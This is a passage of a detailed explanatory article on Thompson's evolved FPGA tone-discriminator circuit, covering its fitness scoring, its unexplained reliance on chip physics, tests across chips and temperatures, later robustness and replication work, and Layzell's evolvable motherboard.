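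Thompson chose this mutation rate after some experiments, guided by Inman Harvey's theory, the Species Adaptation Genetic Algorithm. Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in about 900 places, but the population became much more uniform than that before its scores began to rise. Researchers often take such uniformity as a sign that a search is over, because crossover between near-identical strings produces little new. In Harvey's theory, mutation keeps the search going by moving the whole cluster of similar strings.

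Harvey and Thompson (1996), in *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way*, analysed the run and found that the population travelled far in this way. They suggest that neutral mutations, which leave the score unchanged, may have been crucial. These mutations change which strings the next mutation can reach.

### The scoring

To test a candidate, the equipment first reset the chip to clear anything left over from the previous one, and then loaded the new string. A tone generator played ten tones of half a second each, five at each frequency, with no gaps and in a new random order every time. An analogue integrator, a circuit that adds up a voltage over time, started from zero at each tone and measured the output. If i_t is its reading at the end of tone t, S₁ is the set of five 1 kHz tones and S₁₀ the set of five 10 kHz tones, Thompson defined the score as

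fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ_{t in S₁} i_t − k₂ Σ_{t in S₁₀} i_t |

with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973.

Suppose the integrator reads 40,000 after every 1 kHz tone and 20,000 after every 10 kHz tone. The five 1 kHz readings add up to 200,000, and multiplying by k₁ gives 6.51. The five 10 kHz readings add up to 100,000, and multiplying by k₂ gives 3.28. The difference is 3.23, and the score is a tenth of that, 0.32. A circuit with the two readings swapped would score almost the same, because the formula uses the absolute value of the difference. Thompson did this on purpose, since a search succeeds more easily when more solutions count.

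The search failed when k₁ and k₂ were both set to 1. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output is useless and should score zero, because a square wave is high half the time at either frequency. But the integrator read about 0.7% higher for the 1 kHz wave, which gave copying circuits a positive score. Copying became a *local optimum*, a design that beats everything within a few mutations of it although much better designs exist elsewhere, and the population got stuck there. Thompson therefore measured the error and set k₁ and k₂ so that copying scored zero.

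Earlier experiments had failed for another reason. They scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold voltage that separates a logical 1 from a 0. A circuit stuck at 5 volts is above the threshold for both tones, and so is a circuit whose output sags by a fraction of a volt during one of them. The second circuit is slightly better, but threshold scoring rates the two the same. The integrator measures average voltage, so it detects the sag, and selection can favor the second circuit. This rewards partial progress without a separate shaping term in the formula.

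Evolution can still succeed when the score depends on a threshold. *Evolution in Materio* describes a tone discriminator, loosely based on Thompson's, that was evolved in a different material to distinguish 100 Hz from 5 kHz. The score was the percentage of samples in which the output was on the correct side of 0.1 volts. Some attempts failed, but at least one produced a working device. The task was probably easier than Thompson's in one respect, because its tones were a factor of 50 apart instead of ten.

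Each test on Thompson's chip took five seconds, and everything else took negligible time. Testing 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations therefore took 50 × 5,000 × 5 = 1,250,000 seconds, or 14.5 days, which agrees with the two to three weeks he reports. He was working on another project meanwhile, and says the experiment took up no human time. This is fair for the run itself, but the integrator and the constants came out of earlier failures, and he acknowledges that developing a good evaluation method can be hard work.

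### Five thousand generations

Thompson kept an oscilloscope on the output pin and photographed the behaviour of the best circuit at intervals:

| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 volts | steady 5 volts |
| 220 | copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts | the same |
| 650 | high, with occasional low pulses | roughly a copy of the input |
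| 1100 | almost steady 5 volts | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1400 | mostly high, with strange waveforms | mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2800 | steady 0 volts | 5 volts, with rapid glitches |
| 3500 | steady 0 volts, apart from rare spikes | steady 5 volts, apart from rare spikes |
| 4100 | steady 0 volts | steady 5 volts |

No circuit in the first population could tell the tones apart at all. The best one ignored its input, and its score was slightly above zero only because of measurement noise.

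By generation 220, the best circuit was close to the copying circuit that k₁ and k₂ had made worthless. It differed in the ripple, which was too fast for the chip's gates to switch fully between 0 and 1, so the voltage only wobbled a little below its normal high level. The ripple, or a slight difference in it between the two tones, presumably gave the circuit its score.

At generation 1100, the output was clean for 1 kHz but had the wrong form for 10 kHz, where it was still high about half the time. At generation 1400 neither output was clean, which looks like a step backwards on the oscilloscope, but the averages could be further apart. An output that is high 80% of the time for one tone and 20% for the other scores better than one that is high 100% and 50% of the time. Because the fitness function did not reward clean output, the search replaced a clean partial solution with a messier one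 that it could improve further.

The untidy waveforms lasted for more than a thousand generations, and Thompson says that those at generation 2550 would look absurd to a digital designer. The circuit's logic gates were not working as logic. Sometime before generation 2800, the output also reversed and became low for 1 kHz. The last rare spikes disappeared around generation 4100, and Thompson saw no further change in the next thousand generations. He took the best circuit of generation 5000 as the final one, a choice he calls arbitrary.

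He then tested the circuit at frequencies he had not used during the search. Above 4.5 kHz, the output stayed at 5 volts, and below 1.6 kHz it stayed at 0. In between, it switched rapidly between the two voltages, spending more time at 0 as the frequency fell. Both tones were therefore well outside this switching range, at least on this chip at its usual temperature.

### The cells that were needed

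The finished configuration had many tangled feedback paths and no visible division into parts. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path of wires and function units that could lead to the output and removed everything else from the diagram, which left about half the cells and wires. He counted every input to a function unit as relevant, even those the unit's logical function ignores, because nobody knows exactly how such units behave in loops without a clock.

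Thompson then tested the cells on the chip. A program picked a cell at random and clamped it, fixing the output of its function unit at 0 or 1. The program reran the fitness test over a longer period than in the original run and undid the clamp if the score had dropped. By repeating this process, it built up the largest possible set of clamped cells. In the top left corner, clamping any one cell lowered the score too little for the program to detect, but clamping all of them had a clear effect. Thompson therefore tested this corner by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp in case a stray spike appeared.

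Thompson could not clamp the remaining 32 cells without making the circuit worse. Some of them were not on the diagram of possible paths to the output. The experiment is famous for these "unconnected" cells, which Thompson shaded grey in his drawings. Clamping a grey cell in the top left corner caused only unwanted pulses in the output or a short delay before it switched, but clamping one at the bottom right almost stopped the circuit from working.

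"Unconnected" is slightly misleading for the bottom right cell. No neighbour used the result of its function unit, so by the rules of digital logic that result could not affect the circuit. But two active signals passed through the same cell, so the function unit operated within a few thousandths of a millimetre of wires that the circuit was using.

Thompson thought that the grey cells probably affected their immediate neighbours, perhaps through the shared power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing voltage or current in one conductor disturbs another. Electromagnetic coupling has since become the standard explanation in retellings. Lehman and colleagues, for example, write that the search had learned to use "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling". Thompson and Layzell's later work supports the more limited claim that the grey cells adjust the timing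 of nearby signals, but does not establish how they do so.

Thompson calls it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon for this task, but admits that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong. He did not compare the circuit with a hand-made one under the same restrictions. The search method may also partly explain why the circuit relies on only 32 cells. The fitness function did not reward small circuits, but Thompson points out that algorithms of this kind tend to drift towards designs that most mutations don't harm. Fewer mutations can damage a circuit that relies on fewer cells, so a small working core can emerge as a side effect.

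Human engineers had already produced complex behaviour from a few parts by letting the parts interact freely. Thompson cites the electromechanical "tortoises" that Grey Walter built in 1949 with valves and relays, and Carver Mead's approach to analogue neural chips, which looks for uses for what semiconductor structures naturally do. In those cases a person understood the effects before using them. Thompson's search didn't require that understanding, so he had to study the circuit afterwards to find out how it worked.

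### What happens during a pulse

Thompson and Layzell published an analysis of the circuit in 1999. They could not use the usual method of assigning a job to each part, because the search had not favored separate parts with separate jobs. Instead, they temporarily assumed that every cell was an ideal logic gate and redrew the circuit as a logic diagram. The diagram showed three parts, which they called A, B and C, and several loops that break the rules of digital design.

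Even so, the diagram explained a good deal. In many of the gates, one input can determine the output regardless of the others. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 0 if any input is 0. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of such gates cuts every loop in parts A and B. A multiplexer in part C then feeds its output back to itself without inverting it, so it tends to hold its current value. The circuit's output comes from this loop.

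One cycle of the input therefore runs as follows:

1. The input goes high. Within 20 nanoseconds, all gates in parts A and B settle at fixed values, and part C holds the previous answer.
2. The input stays high for 500 microseconds if the tone is 1 kHz, or for 50 if it is 10 kHz. Nothing detectable happens in the circuit.
3. The input goes low, which frees the loops. Part A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differ according to how long the input was high.
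4. Parts B and C turn this difference into a steady output of 0 or 5 volts. The correct answer is there within 200 nanoseconds of the fall, and part C maintains it while other parts of the circuit continue to oscillate.

Thompson and Layzell found that a single short pulse set the output high and a single long pulse set it low. The time between pulses made no difference as long as it was at least 200 nanoseconds. So the circuit measures the width of a pulse, not the frequency of a tone. Given 50-microsecond pulses a thousand times a second, it should respond as it does to a 10 kHz tone. Every tone used during the search was a square wave, in which pulse width and frequency always change together, so the scoring could not distinguish a circuit that measured width from one that measured frequency. This did no harm for Thompson's purposes, but it would matter to anyone using the circuit on other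 waveforms.

The second step is the strange one. After the first 20 nanoseconds of a long pulse, the circuit is static for 25,000 times as long. If every gate is in the same state at the end of a short pulse as at the end of a long one, the circuit should do the same thing after both, but it does not. Some trace of the elapsed time must therefore remain in the chip outside the logic values.

Thompson and Layzell tried hard to find hidden activity that might be keeping time:

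- They monitored the chip's power consumption. In this type of chip, power use depends on how fast the internal voltages change, and it fell to its resting level during a pulse.
- They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes changed or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still working, and none showed any activity during the pulse.
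- They considered whether very short glitches might be running round the loops and dying out before they reached the pin. To check, they built a fast detector from two cells of the FPGA. It registered nothing.

None of the three tests is conclusive alone, because each could miss a weak enough signal or disturb what it measures. But they rely on different effects and have different weaknesses, and all three gave the same result, so a circulating signal is unlikely to have escaped them all.

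### Attempts to reproduce it

Thompson and Layzell also simulated the circuit in PSPICE, a standard circuit simulator, using a digital model with a wide range of time delays and stray capacitances. The simulated circuit settled within a few tens of nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, as the real one did, but it never distinguished the two pulse widths. They then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, imitating how the FPGA constructs its gates, and matched the relative delays. This version also failed to distinguish the pulse widths, and it too showed no activity during a pulse.

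The failures show that a correct wiring diagram and roughly correct delays aren't enough to reproduce the circuit's behavior. Both versions left out most of the physics of the specific chip, so we can't tell from them which missing effect mattered. But they do rule out the idea that Thompson's circuit was an ordinary logic circuit that merely looked odd.

The history of the run gave better evidence. Thompson had saved data during the search, so he and Layzell could go back to the first circuit that responded to the input frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two frequencies depending on the pulse's length. The circuit's immediate ancestor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits have identical logic diagrams, and the mutations between them changed only details such as which neighbour supplies an input that a function unit does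 not use.

In the digital abstraction, these mutations changed nothing, so a simulator that scored candidates as digital logic would have given both circuits the same score. On the chip, however, the mutations produced the first sign of the ability being selected for, and selection then built on it. This is the clearest demonstration in the case that the search used unmodelled physics. It is also evidence against circulating glitches as the explanation, since both circuits have the same loops.

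### What is still unexplained

By the end of their work, Thompson and Layzell understood the second half of the mechanism well. Part A starts to oscillate slightly differently after a short pulse than after a long one. They could simulate how parts B and C turn this difference into a clean output, and the delays on the connections from A to B and C were crucial. The grey cells are all on or next to these signal paths. When they changed the delays in the simulation, the result resembled what happened when they interfered with the grey cells on the chip. This accounts for what the grey cells contribute, although the physical link between a grey cell and its neighbour's delay is still uncertain.

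Thompson and Layzell could not explain why part A starts differently. They ruled out circulating signals, metastability (in which a gate hovers for a time between 0 and 1), and heat, since a chip that warms or cools during a pulse could in principle act as a slow timer. Their remaining guess, which they could not be sure of, was that a stray capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charges or discharges while the input is high. Pieces of metal and silicon that lie close together can store a little charge, whether or not a designer wants them to. The amount stored would then depend on the length of the pulse and would tip the oscillation one way or the other.

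The guess is plausible, but the effect would have to be slow. The circuit changes from one answer to the other between 4.5 and 1.6 kHz, where the high part of the wave lasts from about 110 to about 310 microseconds, so the effect must still be changing on that scale. A stray capacitance of a hundredth of a picofarad would take 100 microseconds to charge only if the current passed through something like 10 billion ohms. A transistor that is switched on has a resistance of perhaps a few thousand ohms. If the guess is right, the charge is probably leaking through a part of the chip that designers regard as an open switch or an insulator. The failure of the digital simulation, even with stray capacitances in it, would then be unsurprising.

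Thompson and Layzell argue that engineers could have some confidence in the circuit without fully explaining it. An unconventional circuit might work for a long time and then suddenly and permanently change its behaviour, which a five-second test would not reveal. But each high half of the input wave forces all the gates back to the same fixed state, so errors cannot slowly build up in the loops. Thompson and Layzell conclude that such a failure is very unlikely.

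The argument is convincing for the logic, but not for the trace that the pulse leaves behind, which must survive the reset for the circuit to work. That trace is the one effect nobody has identified, and it might drift as the chip ages. Changes in the chip's temperature already shift the frequencies at which the output switches, and the circuit does less well on other chips of the same type.

### A second tone discriminator in 2022

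Research of this kind nearly stopped soon afterwards. Whitley and colleagues think the main reason was that Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, which included Thompson's chip. Xilinx had published what each configuration bit did, but manufacturers kept the formats of later chips secret or encrypted them. Other writers had blamed the long testing times and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Work resumed after enthusiasts reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley and colleagues used it for simpler tasks than Thompson's, including evolving an oscillator meant to run at a set frequency. Its measured frequency varied by up to 100 Hz.

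In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan repeated the tone experiment on an iCE40. They mapped the structure of the old Xilinx chip onto the new one and evolved a circuit that tells tones apart. Their set-up can load over 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier ones, which removes one of the old obstacles, but playing the half-second tones would still take up most of the time in a test like Thompson's.

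Their success shows that Thompson's result was not limited to one discontinued type of chip. It does not settle how his circuit kept time, because a search on a different type of chip may find a different mechanism. Finding out whether the two circuits share a mechanism would require repeating the 1999 tests on the new circuit, starting with whether it is also static while its input is high.

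## Does the circuit work on another chip, and can evolution make sure of it?

Thompson's circuit was scored in one corner of one chip, at the temperature of one laboratory. Nobody has identified the effect its timing depends on, so nobody could calculate how it would behave elsewhere, and Thompson had to move it and measure. It worked better than its reputation suggests, but not well enough to sell as a product.

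### Another region and another chip

Thompson loaded all 50 circuits from the final population, generation 5000, into a different 10 by 10 block of cells on the same chip. The circuit that had been fittest lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of a perfect score. He then continued the search there, and it recovered perfect performance after 100 generations. At 50 circuits per generation and five seconds per test, that is about seven hours, compared with two to three weeks for the original run. When he moved the new population back to the first region, its fittest circuit also lost some of its score, but another member worked perfectly.

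The score depends on average voltages, so if the output still switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts, a loss of 7% would mean it had the wrong voltage for 7% of the time during one tone, or 3.5% of the time during each of the two tones. Averaging the output over half a second would still reveal which tone was playing, but the circuit no longer produced the steady output that the search was meant to achieve.

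The 50 circuits were close relatives that differed in a small number of bits. A less fit circuit could still do well in a new region because a difference that slightly lowers fitness in one region can raise it in another. *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review by Gordon and Bentley, describes a related finding by Layzell. When a fault disabled the best circuit of an evolved population, another member sometimes still worked, because descendants of an earlier and quite different best design had survived. It is unknown whether this also explains Thompson's spare circuits. Anyone who kept the whole population could have tried all 50 on a new patch of silicon in about four minutes.

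There is much less data for a second chip. Thompson and Layzell reported in 1999 that performance was degraded on a nominally identical chip that had not been used in the run, but they gave no figure. Popular accounts often turn this into the claim that the circuit worked on only one chip. Gordon and Bentley wrote that the design was not portable even to another area of the same chip. That is fair if "portable" means that an engineer can copy the configuration and get the same clean output, but it is too strong as a description of what the circuit does elsewhere, since a circuit that keeps 93% of its score has not stopped working. Thompson didn't publish a survey of many chips, so nobody can say on how many the circuit would have been usable.

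### Heat and cold

To heat the chip, Thompson put a 60-watt light bulb next to it. To cool it, he opened all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. He measured the temperature of the chip's case and the output at a range of input frequencies:

| Case temperature | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 23.5 °C | mostly 0 volts, with pulses to 5 volts | steady 5 volts |
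| 31.2 °C | steady 0 volts | steady 5 volts |
| 43.0 °C | steady 0 volts | mostly 5 volts, with pulses to 0 volts |

At 31.2 °C, the output switched back and forth for input frequencies between 1.6 and 4.5 kHz. The higher tone, at 10.4 kHz, was 2.3 times the top of this band, and the bottom of the band was 1.5 times the lower tone. Heat moved the band up until it reached the higher tone, and cold moved it down until it reached the lower one. The temperature had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C during the evolutionary run, and the finished circuit made no errors anywhere in that range.

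Any circuit of this kind will drift as its temperature changes. To measure how long a pulse lasts, a circuit has to compare it with a process of known duration. A clocked design usually relies on a quartz crystal, whose rate changes by only a few millionths as a room warms up. Thompson's circuit could compare the pulse only with its own resistances, capacitances and delays, all of which change with temperature. Designers of analogue circuits often arrange for two such changes to cancel each other out, but a search is unlikely to find such an arrangement unless the score rewards it.

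The size of the drift is also a clue to the unexplained timing. The top of the switching band rose from 4.5 kHz to more than 10.4 kHz in under 12 degrees, or about 7% per degree. Ordinary gate delays change much less than this, and in the wrong direction, because gates of this kind slow down as they warm. By a common rule of thumb, leakage currents in silicon roughly double for every 10 degrees, which is also about 7% per degree. If a stray charge leaked away faster on a hot chip, the circuit would respond to a short pulse as if it were a long one, which is the error Thompson saw. This fits the guess that he and Layzell made later, though three curves from one chip are weak evidence.

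If the band moves at the same rate in the cold, errors at 1 kHz would begin at around 25 °C. The chip got no colder than about 26 °C during the run, so the circuit seems to tolerate hardly more cold than the run required.

### Why selection doesn't remove the dependence

Thompson warned that an evolving circuit can become too closely tailored to the conditions in which it evolves, which is usually called over-specialisation. Selection acts only on differences in score, so if a property of the chip is the same in every test, a circuit that depends on it can score the same as one that doesn't.

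A small example with invented numbers, as an illustration only, shows how this happens. Suppose a circuit treats a pulse as long if it lasts more than T microseconds, and that T = a + b × s. The configuration sets a and b. The part a stands for timing that is the same on every chip, such as timing from an external clock, and s is a stray property that varies from chip to chip. The two tones have pulses of 50 and 500 microseconds, so a circuit works if T lies between those values. On chip A, s is 1, and on chip B it is 0.2:

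| Circuit | T on chip A | T on chip B | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (a = 0, b = 200) | 200 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Q (a = 150, b = 50) | 200 | 160 | 1 | 1 |

On chip A, circuits P and Q have the same threshold and score, so a search that uses only chip A cannot distinguish them by score. If many more configurations resemble P than Q, the search will probably end with one like P. When the search tests every candidate on both chips, Q scores higher than P.

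How the program combines the scores also matters. Suppose a third circuit, R, scores 0.45 on each chip. The average puts P (0.5) ahead of R (0.45). If the program counts only each circuit's worst score, R ranks ahead of P by 0.45 to 0, and the search can then try to improve a circuit that partly works on both chips.

Passing on two chips doesn't guarantee that a circuit will work on every other chip. Circuit P works if s is between 0.25 and 2.5, and Q works for any s up to 7. Here T rises steadily with s, so a circuit that passes at two extremes of s will also pass everywhere between them. If T depended on s in a more complicated way, a circuit could pass at both extremes and fail somewhere between them.

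Simulation doesn't prevent over-specialisation either. Gordon and Bentley point out that John Koza's group evolved analogue circuits in a simulator set to exactly 27 °C, so the scoring didn't favour circuits that would work at other temperatures.

### Forbidding the unusual physics

One remedy is to restrict the search to designs that follow the rules of digital logic. Gordon and Bentley describe how the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, did this for a small programmable chip made by Lattice. The chip could take only about 10,000 reprogrammings before it failed, enough for 200 generations of 50 candidates, so the group scored its candidates in a logic simulator. It also banned feedback so that no candidate could depend on the timing of particular gates. The evolved circuits then give the same answers on any chip of that type operating within the manufacturer's limits, and only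 the delay before the answer appears varies.

With these restrictions, the search can no longer find anything like Thompson's circuit. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) suggests that better designs may lie outside the conventional rules. Restrictions can also make the search harder. The Tsukuba group proposed building circuits from larger ready-made blocks to shorten the strings. According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson objected that larger blocks make each mutation a larger jump. The search needs small steps that each raise the score a little, and with coarse enough blocks it becomes little better than random guessing.

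For the tone task, however, following the digital rules would take only a 100 kHz clock and a counter made of about half a dozen flip-flops (one-bit memories) and a few gates. An engineer who only wanted to separate the two tones would add the clock, and the result would work on every chip.

Designers can also make the clock optional. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) describes a circuit that steers a robot away from walls. It takes echo pulses from two sonars and drives two motors, using 32 bits of memory and a few flip-flops. Gordon and Bentley explain that the search determined whether the clock controlled the circuit's changes of state, and that the result mixed clocked and unclocked behaviour. They add that an ordinary clocked version of the controller could not have produced the same behaviour with so few parts.

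### Scoring on several chips at once

The other remedy is to vary, during the run, the conditions that will vary in use. At the end of the 1996 paper, Thompson proposed using about ten chips of the same type, chosen from separate batches so that they would differ as much as possible. Electric heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would cover the permitted range. The program would load every candidate circuit onto all the chips and score its performance across them.

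The chips would run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer than with one chip. Testing ten chips one after another would have stretched it from two weeks to about five months. Using several chips requires extra equipment and makes the task harder. Thompson said success was not certain, since no experiment can include every combination of conditions. He hoped to make general solutions easier for the search to find than specialised ones.

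He then tried a version of this plan with five chips, and the paper on it is Thompson (1998), in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*. He called the apparatus the Evolvatron. Gordon and Bentley summarise the experiment. Thompson first listed the things that could upset the tone circuit, which he called its operational envelope:

- temperature and supply voltage;
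- manufacturing differences between chips, and their packaging;
- the circuit's position on the chip;
- the electronics around the chip, and the load on its output.

Thompson held the five chips at the limits of this envelope and let the final population of the earlier experiment continue to evolve on them. Gordon and Bentley report that some robustness evolved in four of the five cases. This is encouraging, but Thompson had hoped for more, because a manufacturer needs the circuit to work in every case. Their account doesn't mention a clock. If there was none, the circuits must still have timed the pulses by physical effects in the silicon, and the extra chips would have pushed the search towards effects they shared.

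The next experiment added a clock that the search could use or ignore. Its paper is Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a student presentation at the University of São Paulo, set out the method. The task was again to separate 1 kHz from 10 kHz in a block of 10 by 10 cells, and any cell could be clocked or not. The program tested each candidate on four chips at once and kept only the worst result:

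F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

E_c = (1/2T) × | Σ_{t in S₁} i_t − Σ_{t in S₁₀} i_t | − P_c

The first part of E_c is the familiar difference between the integrator readings for the two sets of tones on chip c, where T is the number of tones. P_c is a penalty for an output that keeps switching during a single tone. The program appears to count the changes in the output during each tone and penalise all but the first, since the output has to switch once when the tone changes. In 1996, stray pulses lowered the score only through their effect on the average voltage.

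The search was also simpler. It kept one string instead of 50, made three random changes to it, and undid them if the score fell. It used no crossover, and a person decided when to stop. Silva and Floriano say that the final circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature.

The robust circuit also used the clock, a 6 MHz signal. Gordon and Bentley report that a digital simulation in PSPICE behaved exactly like the real circuit, whereas the 1996 circuit had failed the same kind of test. So the robust circuit did not depend on hidden analogue effects, even though nothing in the set-up had forbidden them. Silva and Floriano end their slides by saying that nobody can explain exactly why it works. That is hard to reconcile with such a good simulation, though people may have struggled to describe the circuit's method in ordinary terms.

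The circuit was still unusual, with many transient signals in simulation, brief changes that a tidy digital design would avoid or ignore. Gordon and Bentley say this led Thompson to hypothesize that evolution can find circuits that are robust because they obey the digital model, but that human digital designers would not consider.

The experiment both introduced a clock and tested circuits on several chips, so it doesn't show that testing on several chips was the reason the evolved circuits no longer relied on the analogue effects. The clock alone may have been enough. If a steady time signal is available from the start, it may be easier to evolve a circuit that uses it than one that builds a timer out of stray charge, even on one chip. A run with the clock on a single chip would have helped to separate the two explanations.

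Varied tests do not always produce general solutions, even in ordinary logic. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, and scored the candidates on only some of the 64 possible inputs. Gordon and Bentley report that none of the evolved circuits was correct for all 64, even when the program chose a new random set of inputs for every generation. Temperature and voltage are probably easier to generalise over, because they change smoothly. A circuit that works at 20 °C and at 40 °C has a good chance of working at 30 °C, whereas correct answers to some multiplications are much weaker evidence that a circuit will get the others right.

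Adrian Stoica and colleagues applied the same principle to simulation and hardware. The circuits they evolved on transistor arrays sometimes worked on the chip but not in the simulator. They therefore tested some candidates in each generation on the chip and others in simulation, so that a design that relied on a peculiarity of either would eventually lose points. Gordon and Bentley note that Stoica's group also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in the two, to look for effects missing from the simulator.

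### Evolving again when conditions change

A third approach is to repair the circuit in use when it drifts. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes this for circuits whose chip stays connected to the evolutionary program. When a change in temperature pushes the circuit's error above a set threshold, the search resumes, possibly from the old population, and stops when a new circuit brings the error back down. Experimenters tried this in simulations and on real transistor arrays at controlled temperatures. In related work for future NASA missions, evolution in place restored the functions of a programmable chip at up to 280 °C.

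The approach needs time and equipment for scoring. Greenwood, in *On the Practicality of Using Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method*, works through the case of a controller that points a satellite's antenna. Each test takes 625 milliseconds, plus 3.8 milliseconds to load the candidate. Testing 100 candidates over 500 generations takes 50,000 tests and about 8.7 hours, which is acceptable if the satellite has to communicate every 10 hours but not if it has to every 6. Greenwood concludes that nobody can claim such a repair method works without showing that it finishes before the deadline.

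Thompson's circuit took seven hours to adapt to a new region, which gives an idea of the delay. A product that adapted itself this way would also need a built-in tone generator and integrator, both of which would have to be more reliable than the circuit they were testing.

### Evolution on modern FPGAs

Most of these experiments stopped when the Xilinx chip they relied on was no longer available. In 2021, Whitley and colleagues returned to the question of transfer using the Lattice iCE40. They first checked that the method worked at all by evolving 50 circuits for 100 generations to make the output voltage change as much as possible from one sample to the next. The amplitude rose in a few sudden jumps. They attribute the jumps to the wiring, since a group of cells may develop for some time before one mutation connects it to the output.

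They then evolved the oscillator meant to run at a set frequency. A microcontroller counted the pulses in one second, and the score was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n is the count. The best circuit reached a quarter of the maximum score in 70 generations and the maximum five generations later. Its output was an almost constant high voltage with dips at irregular intervals.

A pulse count doesn't show whether the pulses are regular, so 1,000 pulses bunched into half a second score the same as 1,000 evenly spaced. With hundreds of noisy one-second tests, some circuit is likely to hit the target exactly by luck, and the winning circuit's frequency did wander afterwards. Whitley and colleagues list the short test as one possible reason for the unsteadiness, along with the steepness of the scoring formula and the small size of the transistors on a modern chip.

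The transfer results were worse than Thompson's. Whitley and colleagues loaded the oscillator onto three other chips of the same model. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the original, with a stronger signal. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output dropped to zero, but it recovered once the chip returned to its usual temperature. At 7 °C, the normal output did not appear for several minutes, until the chip had warmed back up to that temperature.

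The sample is small, with one evolved circuit and three chips, but this circuit nearly fits the popular claim about Thompson's, that it worked only on the chip where it evolved. The comparison also suggests that a circuit's tolerance for a change of chip depends a good deal on its task. Thompson's tones were a factor of ten apart, so his circuit could drift a long way before it made an error, whereas an oscillator that must produce one frequency has no such margin.

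These differences also slow down the research. Whitley and colleagues could not divide a population among several chips to test many candidates at once, because the same circuit would score differently on different chips. Thompson's plan of testing every candidate on every chip avoids this problem but doesn't speed up the search.

### Tuning each device separately

Engineers sometimes want a configuration that fits a single device. Whitley and colleagues argue that designing around each chip's small imperfections is wasteful when a search might put them to use. One of their examples is a 2006 study by Eiichi Takahashi and others, in which clock signals reached different parts of a chip at slightly different moments. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted each chip's timing after manufacture until the parts were synchronized.

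Gordon and Bentley describe a similar use in mobile phones. The components of an analogue filter never come out of the factory exactly as specified, so a group led by Masahiro Murakawa used evolution to tune each filter chip to its intended behaviour. Manufacturers can then use cheaper components and throw away fewer chips. The settings for one filter would probably be wrong for the next, but this doesn't matter because every chip is tuned separately.

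These examples depend less on the individual device than the 1996 tone circuit does. Human designers had already laid out the filter and the clocked chip, and the search made only small corrections. An engineer can also say which imperfection each correction makes up for, which nobody can do for the tone circuit. Some products, such as chips that prove their identity, even rely on differences between devices.

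Physical neural networks have the same problem. They compute with a physical process, such as currents through adjustable resistors or light through optical parts, instead of digital arithmetic. A designer can train such a network in simulation and copy the settings onto the hardware, but each device will apply them with its own small errors. If the training includes measurements from the real device, the settings adjust to those errors, much as Thompson's population adjusted to a new region of the chip. Those settings are specific to that device, so a second device needs at least some training of its own. If thousands of devices are needed, it makes sense to train one set of settings for all of them and then briefly calibrate each one.

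## How did a circuit evolved to oscillate end up receiving radio signals?

At Sussex, Paul Layzell built his own board for evolving circuits instead of using a commercial chip. He wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate with no input signal, and half of his runs produced one. Some other circuits amplified signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell presented this result as an "evolved radio" at a congress in Honolulu in May 2002.

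### A board for any kind of part

Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, describes a board he designed to avoid two problems he saw with FPGAs. The manufacturer decides what the cells and wiring can do, so a researcher cannot find out which parts suit evolution best, and nobody can probe the circuit inside the chip.

Up to six small boards plug into the motherboard, and they can carry transistors, amplifiers or whole integrated circuits. Each board uses up to eight lines, for a total of 48. Electronic switches join the lines, so the program can connect any leg of any part to any other. The switches form a triangular grid instead of a square one because joining line 3 to line 7 is the same as joining line 7 to line 3. A PC can set all of the roughly 1,500 switches in less than a millisecond.

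Some configurations connect the power supply directly to zero volts. A closed switch behaves like a resistor of at least 50 ohms and burns out above about 25 milliamps. Any such short circuit passes through at least two switches, so its resistance is at least 100 ohms and a 2.5-volt supply can drive at most 25 milliamps through it. Layzell concluded that no configuration could destroy the board at or below that voltage.

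Random strings caused another difficulty. If half the switches are closed, almost every line connects to every other and the transistors do nothing. In one experiment, Layzell therefore limited the number of closed switches. For each of the 48 rows, the string had one bit for the switch to the row's own column and specified three further switches, each with a six-bit column number and an on/off bit. That makes 1 + 3 × 7 = 22 bits per row and 1,056 bits for the board, and no string can close more than four switches per row.

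The switches are physical parts too, and a search can use their physical properties. In an early experiment, Layzell started the search with a poor handmade NOT gate that used one transistor. Over 470 generations its score rose from 32,000 to 97,000, although the circuit was still essentially the same. The search had used every free line to connect the transistor to zero volts. The switches act as resistors, and several side by side have a lower combined resistance than one, which let the output swing further between high and low.

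### Why oscillators normally need a capacitor

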